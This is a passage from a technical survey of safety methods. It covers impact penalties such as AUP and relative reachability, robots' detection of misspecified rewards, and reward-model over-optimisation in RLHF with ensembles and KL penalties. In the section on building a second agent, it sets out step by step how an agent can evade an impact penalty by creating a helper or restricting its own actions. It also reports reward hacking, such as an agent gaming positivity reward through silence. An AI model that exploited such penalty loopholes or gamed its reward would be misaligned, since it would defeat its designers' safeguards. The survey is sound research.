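where θ is a list of cost weights of fixed total size. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with θ. If the most likely β is low for every θ, each hypothesis makes the person look almost random, which suggests that the person cares about something the robot doesn't know about.

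Twelve people demonstrated how to move a cup of coffee with a robot arm. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right explanation for ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low under every hypothesis.

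The test failed when the two goals overlapped. When the person started in a different position, some movements that avoided their body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently interpreted them as avoiding the laptop. Alice's carpet would cause the same error. Demonstrations that avoided only the person lowered the robot's confidence again, so varied evidence can help. A more flexible hypothesis space needs more such evidence, because some hypothesis will nearly always fit a few demonstrations. Low confidence also doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the model of human error is wrong.

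In a separate study, another 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were trying to change. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the robot did have the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but not that it completed the task better or understood them better. The method keeps the robot from learning something wrong from a correction, but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, says that the robot should ideally also identify the missing feature, but that one correction rarely contains enough information to do so.

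### Choosing what to do instead

When a robot detects that its hypotheses are inadequate, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it either stop and ask, or ignore the correction and continue with its original task. Suppose Alice pushes the arm away from a vase. A robot with no feature for vases can't explain the push, so if it ignores the push and returns to its planned path, it will break the vase. Stopping would save the vase, while obeying Alice, as in Milli and colleagues' method, would save it only if she keeps watching and gives the right orders. Freedman and colleagues recommend returning to a safe baseline policy when someone makes a choice that the robot's model ruled out, but the designer has to know which policy is safe.

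All these defaults work only when the robot sees human behaviour it cannot explain. In the example that opened this section, nobody pushes the arm or gives an order, and every hypothesis favours the direct route, so the robot receives no warning.

An impact penalty doesn't need the true reward to be among a robot's hypotheses. Relative reachability, one such penalty, would penalise breaking a vase even if nobody had given the robot evidence about vases, as long as the robot's description of the world records whether the vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues expect a built-in penalty to prevent side effects more reliably than human oversight alone, because an agent may not generalise from the situations in which people supervised it. They suggest combining the two so that people can provide less feedback, but did not test the combination.

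## Tests of penalties when their own assumptions are wrong

An impact penalty can protect a vase that no reward hypothesis includes, but it relies on other assumptions, namely that the designer can find a workable penalty weight, define a safe no-op and measure the right kind of change. If one of these assumptions fails, the agent may stall, which usually warns the designer before anything breaks, or it may finish its task normally and leave damage behind.

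### Scoring AUP on rewards it never saw

Only one experiment appears to have scored AUP against a large number of possible true rewards, and it is in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. It fixes the correction in the delayed specification game at step 10, so an agent that follows policy π until then scores

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^{i}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_i)\big] + \gamma^{10}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V_R(s_{10})\big]\right]$$

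The sum is what the agent earns while it is ignorant, and the last term is what it can still earn after the correction. The researchers compared an AUP agent with one that followed the best policy for the visible reward. They used two of the earlier gridworlds, Options (the crate) and Damage (the pacing person). Neither agent saw the rewards used for scoring.

| True reward | AUP's lead in Options | AUP's lead in Damage |
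|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 random rewards, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Negation of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

The intended reward gives 1 point for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. AUP's large lead on this reward is expected because its designers built it to pass these tests. Its small loss on the negated reward is more interesting, because in that case the reward's designer wants the crate in the corner or the person knocked over.

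The difference arises because the side effect is irreversible. With γ = 0.996, losing 2 points at every step forever amounts to 2/0.004 = 500, which is close to AUP's lead on the intended reward. If the designer turns out to want the side effect, the AUP agent can still cause it after the correction, so it loses only 2 points for each of the ten steps before then, or 20 in total. AUP therefore did well even when the guess about the side effect had the wrong sign, but only because the agent was corrected. Without the correction, it would have lost about 500 on the negation.

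The random rewards give weaker support. AUP did better on 780 of the 1,000 in Options, but its median lead was only about 4% of the 250 points that the best possible reward could yield. In Damage it did better on 493, no better than chance. These rewards came from the same uniform distribution as AUP's 20 auxiliary rewards, so AUP's assumption about possible goals was correct in this part of the test.

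The researchers don't know why Damage gave a different result. One possible reason is that the person paces back and forth, so the world never stays in a state that scores well under a random reward. With the person gone, the agent can stay in such a state, so the side effect may help with about as many random rewards as it hurts.

The study also tried AUP without the absolute value, and the agent behaved the same way, so the scores are no evidence on whether a designer should penalise gains. They show that an agent can tolerate a badly wrong guess at the reward if the side effect is permanent and the correction is early and certain.

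### A penalty weight outside the workable range

The gridworld agent in the original AUP study stalls when the penalty weight λ exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues found that side effects returned in the Options gridworld when λ was small. A designer who sets λ too high can tell from the stall, before the agent has damaged anything. When λ is too low, the agent reaches the goal promptly, and the designer discovers the error only after the agent has pushed the crate into the corner.

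The penalty also works well only within a range of discount factors. When the discount factor was low, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement incurred a large penalty. Performance in Options was best at about 0.996 and fell as the discount factor approached 1, because the agent then needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

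Stalling can also be hard to interpret. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley describe agents that reached the 1,000-step limit as either too conservative or too inept to finish the level. If a designer mistakes ineptitude for caution and lowers the penalty weight λ, this weakens the protection against side effects without making the agent any better at the task.

Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may go straight from a value where the agent does nothing to one where it does harm. In the earlier example of an acceptable plan and a harmful one, the safe range for λ was about 1.9 to 5. A designer who starts at 11 and subtracts 5 each time tries 6, where the agent does nothing, and then 1, where it carries out the harmful plan. Halving λ each time would work here, since 5 is more than twice 1.9, but the designer doesn't know how wide the range is. Naiff and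 Goel consider choosing the weight an open problem even when the penalty itself is correct.

The self-adjusting λ in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* can control how often harm occurs but is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A stall is a useful warning only if the agent can safely do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, the default outcome of doing nothing is a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

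Suppose the car has reached its last chance to steer round a bend. The agent's total attainable utility is 100 if it steers smoothly, 95 if it steers sharply and spills the coffee, and 0 if it crashes. Comparing each action with the no-op gives these penalties before scaling:

| Action | Attainable utility | Losses only | Losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer smoothly | 100 | 0 | 100 |
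| Steer sharply and spill the coffee | 95 | 0 | 95 |

A penalty on losses alone doesn't penalize spilling the coffee. A penalty that also covers gains is worse, because spilling the coffee reduces the penalty and crashing reduces it to zero. AUP's usual scaling term would be zero here, so the agent couldn't compute the scaled penalty. Simulating several more no-ops doesn't help on a road with many bends, because the car crashes in every simulation and the penalty is zero for all three actions.

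Lindner and colleagues suggest a case in which the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is already moving. Starting the inaction baseline at the beginning of the journey fails in that case too. They also object to rollouts in which the agent acts once and then does nothing. A robot considering a jump would have to assume it can't prepare to land, so the predicted effects would include a fall it could easily avoid.

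The same problem can occur on a much larger scale. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, consider an agent that uses the future-task method and prevents a hostile AI system from wrecking the world. In the simulated baseline, where the agent does nothing, the hostile system succeeds and no future task remains possible. The agent's credit for task i is then

$$\min\big(V_i(s),\,V_i(b)\big) = \min\big(V_i(s),\,0\big) = 0$$

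for everything it might do. Having prevented the disaster, it has no further reason to avoid side effects. Relative reachability with the same baseline would also fall to zero, since the agent can't lose access to states that were already out of reach in the baseline.

In all these cases, the failure becomes apparent only after the damage is done. The spilled coffee doesn't affect the driving, and if the car stalls, the accident has already happened.

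Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe policy to replace the no-op, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Nayebi compares the world after an action with the world before it. The standard would then be an intact car, and the spilled coffee would count if one of the auxiliary scores depended on it. But changes the agent didn't cause would also count, so in a changing world the agent could again have a reason to interfere.

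### What the measure leaves out

A penalty can also measure the wrong thing even when it compares the right situations. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each earn 20 points a day, but one produces 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen. Their scores are 20 − 2λ and 20 − 5λ, so the agent prefers the toxic reaction to the other at every positive λ. Above λ = 10, both scores are negative and the agent shuts the plant down.

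A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it until the plant runs will therefore get toxic waste as soon as production begins. The designer can tell from the earlier shutdown that the agent is cautious about mass, but cannot tell that mass is the wrong measure until the waste appears.

The designer could give toxic waste a worse value than oxygen, but would then have to specify which effects matter, as with the original reward. Turner and colleagues suggest learning some of these distinctions from related tasks. An agent could first learn to handle vases, clean a factory and make widgets, then use those tasks as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. The penalty would then cover broken vases, messes and damaged equipment without a separate rule for each. It would still miss harms that don't affect any of the tasks, and it would miss a broken vase if the agent's description of the world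 didn't include vases. An agent that is uncertain about its reward would likewise miss a harm if none of its reward hypotheses counted it.

Too much detail causes a different failure. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny disturbance can eventually change almost everything. Suppose an agent predicts the world so precisely that crossing a room in any way changes 100 units of detail, and breaking a vase changes one more. If crossing the room earns 50 points, the agent stands still unless λ is below 0.5. At those values, breaking the vase adds less than half a point to the penalty, so the agent breaks it rather than take a detour that loses 2 points.

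Lindner and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat, but chaos can still affect broad features such as the weather, and an advanced agent might choose its own description. They recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact courses of events, an idea from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Averaged over all other disturbances, a robot's footsteps hardly change the chance of a hurricane, but hitting a vase greatly raises the chance that it breaks. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this idea.

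Schimpf and Fluri argue that when an agent can't observe the whole world, prediction errors build up in its rollouts, especially with the future-task method, which has to simulate the baseline from the start. They expect AUP to work somewhat better, because an agent can learn a value function without seeing everything. But values learned in a simulator may be wrong when the agent first acts in the real world. They have not tested these points with experiments. Such errors need not make the agent stall, so the designer may notice them only when something breaks.

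### Good changes that the penalty discourages

The chemical plant might also discover a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. An impact penalty would discourage the plant from using it, just as AUP discourages a robot from repairing a lift. Schimpf and Fluri raise the same objection for a case with much larger stakes. They argue that a well-intentioned AI system might have to take drastic action to stop a dangerous AI, and that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method can't distinguish helpful drastic actions from harmful ones.

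This failure is a kind of stall, but people may never notice it. If the agent completes its assigned task and leaves the carbon dioxide alone, nobody learns that it could have done more. People may discover that it held back from preventing a disaster only after the disaster happens.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for feedback when the penalty is high. A reader of Schimpf and Fluri's post similarly proposed that, instead of stalling without explanation, the agent report the side effect holding it back and let a person decide whether to allow it. One of the post's authors replied that almost every decision rules something out, so an agent that asked about every conflict would pass nearly all its decisions to people. The person would also have to understand the plan well enough to judge it.

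### Building a second agent

Stuart Armstrong's objection is about an agent that finds a gap between what a penalty measures and what its designer meant. The clearest example is in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot in a long corridor earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. The corridor has alcoves beside it, and a robot that enters one gains the permanent ability to teleport, which represents great power. To discourage this, the designer adds one auxiliary reward of 1 for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

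The robot starts two moves from an alcove and needs one more to teleport to the red button. With γ = 0.9, its attainable value for the auxiliary reward is 0.9³ = 0.73. A step towards the alcove raises this to 0.81 and a step away lowers it to 0.66. If λ is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from an alcove.

Now suppose there are spare parts nearby. The robot can get round the penalty as follows:

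1. It builds and programs a helper while staying two moves from the alcove. The quickest way for the robot to reach the red button is still to go there itself, so its attainable value remains 0.73 and it pays no penalty.
2. It switches the helper on and does nothing from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty.
3. The helper enters the alcove, teleports to the blue button and earns the robot its reward.

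This is worthwhile if building the helper takes at least three turns fewer than walking to the button. The trick works because the penalty measures what the robot could achieve if it pursued the auxiliary reward, while taking the helper's program as fixed. Adding the helper's abilities to the penalty is difficult. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong's longer treatment, compares the helper to a boulder rolling past the red button. A boulder can't decide to turn, so it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve by doing so.

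An agent can also evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions, so a ban on building robots wouldn't remove the loophole. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot avoids a short path because the path passes too close to the red button. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the path without becoming more able to press the button.

The designer gets no warning. The original robot stands still with a penalty of zero, as it might if λ were too high. Someone who watches only that robot could conclude it is too cautious and lower λ, while the helper is already gaining power.

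Under an inaction baseline, the helper can get round a penalty on gains but not one on losses. For example, if the robot gives the helper its only pair of legs, the robot can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalised, unless the helper still obeys its orders. Armstrong therefore concludes that the helper undermines AUP much more than relative reachability. This is awkward for AUP, which penalises gains to keep agents from becoming powerful.

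Rollouts let the penalty capture some of the helper's effects. A reader pointed out that if the helper starts work whenever the robot waits, its effects will appear in a simulation of the robot waiting. Armstrong accepted this and revised the argument. When the rollouts consist of no-ops, the helper has to keep the robot's measured abilities roughly constant, but the penalty still doesn't limit the helper's own abilities.

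In reply to the original example, Turner wrote that solving this was probably "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Under the longer post, another reader argued that simple measures would not be enough in complex environments. The reader noted that whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase depends on his age and much else, and suggested that a robust penalty might need equally detailed rules. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled well and that responsibility was a distraction. SafeLife supports the point about scale, but agents there couldn't program a helper, so it isn't evidence about Armstrong's loophole.

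One proposed fix penalises the agent for becoming better at its own task instead of at auxiliary goals. A helper that makes the task easier would then increase the penalty. But this fix no longer protects against ordinary side effects. A robot that breaks a vase can still cross the room just as well, so breaking the vase would incur no penalty.

Nayebi's 2025 framework ranks obedience, access to the off switch, honesty and low impact above the task, and assumes that any agent the system creates inherits the same values. Armstrong's helper can have exactly the same objective as the robot that built it, so inheritance alone would not close the loophole as long as the penalty in that objective refers to the original robot's abilities. Nayebi's scores may avoid this because they describe the state of the world, such as whether the off switch works, and so would change no matter which agent tampered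 with the switch. They would reflect the helper's other effects only if the designer had included a score for them.

The assumption of inheritance is also hard to check from outside. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break these rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A more recent proposal, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, limits harm to the people an agent affects and lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit. Such a limit could also cover harm done by a helper, provided the agent predicts what the helper will do.

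## Language-model experiments on reward-model ensembles and KL penalties

Developers can't write helpfulness down as a formula, so they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to give helpful answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. It uses the same kind of formula as in the Atari experiments of Brown, Coleman and colleagues.

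The developer then uses reinforcement learning, usually PPO, to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that draws n answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

The reward model is a proxy reward that is fairly accurate for answers similar to the ones people compared, but training pushes the language model towards other kinds of answer. Eventually the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

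### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human comparisons are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

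They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the reference policy, which averages $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the new policy's answers. The unit is the nat. If the reference policy gives some answer half the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

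$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and returns to its starting value at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

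Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The proxy models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

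### How the two remedies carry over

An ensemble of reward models is only a rough sample from a reward posterior, because its members are usually separate best fits to the same preference comparisons. They differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so they may not cover all the reward functions consistent with those comparisons.

A KL penalty is an even rougher match for an impact penalty, because it measures only the model's outputs, not their effects. Suppose an agent is tidying someone's files, and the reference policy would delete the backup folder 30% of the time. Always deleting it adds log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, to the penalty. If the agent keeps the folder but replaces ten words in its report with synonyms that the reference policy would each choose 5% of the time, the replacements add 30 nats, about 25 times as much, even though they are harmless.

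The KL penalty uses the reference policy as its baseline rather than inaction, so it does not penalise an agent for damage that the reference policy would have done just as often. Turner similarly suggested replacing the no-op with a policy that represents normal behaviour. This approach works only if normal behaviour is acceptable.

Most of the experiments below measure only the quality of answers. They are good evidence about how the two kinds of caution handle a faulty reward, but only indirect evidence about side effects.

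### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores of k reward models into one:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - c\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

The constant c sets how much disagreement lowers the score. A whole answer counts as one action, so taking one minimum per trajectory is the same as taking one per step.

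The zero-point problem arises here because people's preferences depend only on differences between scores, which leaves each ensemble member's zero arbitrary. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

If R(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, a language model with a KL penalty maximises

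$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy has a simple form, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Add a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

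The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability, whatever its score.

### Three answers and three reward models

Suppose someone asks how much of a medicine to take. Answer A refers them to the leaflet, B confidently states a dose, and C first asks about their age and other medicines. The last column uses c = 0.5.

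| Answer | Reference probability | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.38 | 6, 7, −1 | 4 | −1 | −2.33 |
| C | 0.02 | 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |

Without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the variance rule both select C, which every reward model scores fairly well. With a KL penalty on the mean score and λ = 1, the best policy gives B 91% of the time, A 7% and C 2%. If λ rises above about 6.6, A becomes the most likely answer. C is never the most likely answer, because B has a higher mean score and a higher reference probability.

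If the third reward model gave B a low score because the dose is wrong, taking the minimum of the three scores leads to the better choice. But all three models may have learned to score answers higher for asking questions, because the better answers in their training comparisons happened to ask them. In that case, C could be a way of avoiding the original question, and the KL penalty would help by keeping it rare.

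A developer can also combine the methods. With the minimum score and a KL penalty at λ = 1, the policy gives A, the leaflet, 68% of the time, because C is too unfamiliar and B is too doubtful.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the three rules into one formula:

$$\tilde R = -\eta \log \mathbb{E}_i\left[e^{-R_i/\eta}\right]$$

The formula describes an adversary who can choose a worse distribution of rewards but is penalized for moving away from the believed one. It approaches the mean as η grows and the minimum as η shrinks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2η. At η = 1, the formula gives B a score of 0.10. The variance rule gives B −2.33, which is lower than B's score from any of the three reward models, because B's scores are far from normal.

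Hahami and colleagues set η equal to the KL weight, which saves the developer from choosing a second constant, but they say this is for simplicity and that the two play different roles. They also derive a version with the signs reversed, by treating a high reward as something to infer by Bayesian inference. That version scores B at 6.2, well above its mean, so uncertainty makes a doubtful answer more attractive. The caution in the original version therefore comes from the adversary, not the posterior. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they note that a variance estimate from five reward models is typically off by about 71%.

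### What ensembles prevented

In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with small open models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels at random because people often disagree about which answer is better.

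Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the variance rule over-optimised, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

The minimum and the variance rule worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, they reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2 for the same protection, which kept the gold score considerably lower. In this experiment, combining an ensemble with a KL penalty worked better than the KL penalty alone, because the ensemble dealt with some of the errors that would otherwise have needed a much stronger penalty.

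The disagreement between ensemble members shows how the variance rule helps. With noisy labels, training on the mean reward raised the variance between members to about 2.5 times its initial level, because the language model found answers that only some members overrated. Training with the variance rule raised the variance by only about 20%.

This test was favourable in one respect because the researchers flipped labels at random, whereas people share many mistakes, such as preferring an answer for its length.

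### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and a more varied ensemble. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles built from different pretrained models with ensembles built from the same one.

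The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on the answers that optimisation produced. When two members with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy in these proportions of cases, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
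|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

The rule for combining rewards mattered less than the variety of the ensemble. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives.

Even in the varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

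A simple model explains why disagreement doesn't reveal such errors. Suppose each member's score is

$$R_i = R_{\text{true}} + b + e_i$$

where b is an error they all share and $e_i$ is a member's own error. The variance between members depends only on the $e_i$. Averaging five members cuts the variance of their independent errors to a fifth and leaves b as it was. The minimum doesn't remove b either. This is the same failure as a robot whose sampled reward functions all ignore vases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that a developer needs information from outside the ensemble to estimate the shared part.

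Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, so the evaluation could share the ensemble's errors. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a separate language model, to judge the answers. Its judgements showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's scores did.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling reduces the harm from faulty rewards, which is consistent with the improved win rates. Neither result shows that the remaining harm is small.

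### Cheaper and more Bayesian reward models

Training several complete reward models takes a lot of computation, and so does running them all during policy training. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation, in which members share one large network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. Members that share a network will probably make more of the same errors, which is a drawback if ensembles are useful because their members vary.

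Other researchers estimate a posterior around a single reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which approximates the posterior over the adapter weights with a normal distribution. The paper reports that earlier work used the resulting uncertainty to reduce over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. The paper's own method treats the reward as unknown and infers a posterior from a few examples at the time of use.

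These methods are closer to Bayes' rule than an ensemble is, but their posterior covers only the weights they allow to vary. If the rest of the network represents a wrong dose and a right one identically, no setting of the final layer can separate them. Hahami and colleagues add that the spread must match the reward model's real errors, and that ordinary preference training makes this less likely because it gives a slight preference and an overwhelming one the same label.

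*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's reward score in best-of-n sampling. The estimate is meant to be high for answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. This could catch an error that all members of an ensemble share, provided the answers that exploit it also look unusual. Eisenstein and colleagues had called for methods of this kind because the members of an ensemble may all agree about answers far from their training data.

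### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy close to the reference policy can't exploit the reward model badly, rather than on disagreement among several reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this assumption holds depends on how often the reference policy would produce answers with extreme scores.

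A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with a score of about t with probability t⁻³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case. The new policy gives such answers slightly more often and otherwise behaves as before:

| Score of the rare answers | How often the new policy gives them | Gain in average score | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
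|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.0024 nats | 10 nats |

If reward-model scores have a heavy tail, a policy can get the same increase in average score with less and less KL divergence by producing rarer answers with higher scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward stays the same. Such policies exist, but training might not find them.

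The outcome is much better if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward. In that case, the true reward under the best policy grows without bound as the developer lowers λ, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues scored random text and ordinary model output with two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

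Light tails alone don't explain why RLHF works, because over-optimisation still happens. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors are not independent of the true reward. A reward model that overrates long answers, for example, makes its largest errors on answers that are also worse, so optimising for those errors lowers the true reward. Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it would be a poor choice for an application such as a trading agent, whose real profits and losses are sometimes enormous.

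### When the reference policy is an imitation

Developers usually make the reference policy by training a model to imitate people. The KL penalty keeps the new policy close only to this model, although developers want the policy to behave like the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy close to the model can still behave very differently from the people in unfamiliar situations.

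The argument is similar to Cohen and Hutter's about events that have never happened. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable model of how people behave. For each model, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until some new event E and then maximizes reward. Evidence from before E can't distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the longer program some probability. If that program is 20 bits longer, its prior probability is about a million times smaller, and switching to it adds roughly 14 nats of KL divergence. This increase occurs only once, and the agent can then pursue reward for the rest of its life.

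More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest events that have not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

The experiment tested for the effect in Mixtral, an open model that was nearly state of the art at the time. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent had a fixed allowance of KL divergence for each conversation instead of a KL penalty.

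With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern of silence on both sides. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent required very little further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, but less completely. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

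A total divergence of 20 nats averages less than 0.1 nats per token over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). A developer who saw only that average might think the policy had barely changed. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

The experiment shows that a strange policy can be close to an imitation in KL divergence, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

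Their remedy applies worst-case planning to the reference policy. The agent keeps the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two equally plausible models give an empty reply probabilities of 0.1 and 0. If the reference policy used their average, 0.05, a policy that always stayed silent for one turn would have a KL divergence of about 3 nats from it on that turn. Using the minimum, 0, makes the divergence infinite, which forbids silence.

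If the true model of the person is among those the agent keeps, a limit on divergence from this cautious imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. When the minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, they wouldn't rely on one without a strong argument that it covered the relevant possibilities.

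### Penalties on the states an agent visits

Small changes in behaviour can add up when an agent acts many times. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for a simulated patient. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the program gives slightly less insulin at each step, every action looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

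They therefore penalize the change in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, written μ. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

χ² is much stricter about rare things. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference gives one time in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats and χ² is about a million. In the heavy-tailed table above, the square root of χ² rises from about 316 to 3,162 between the two rows, while the KL divergence falls.

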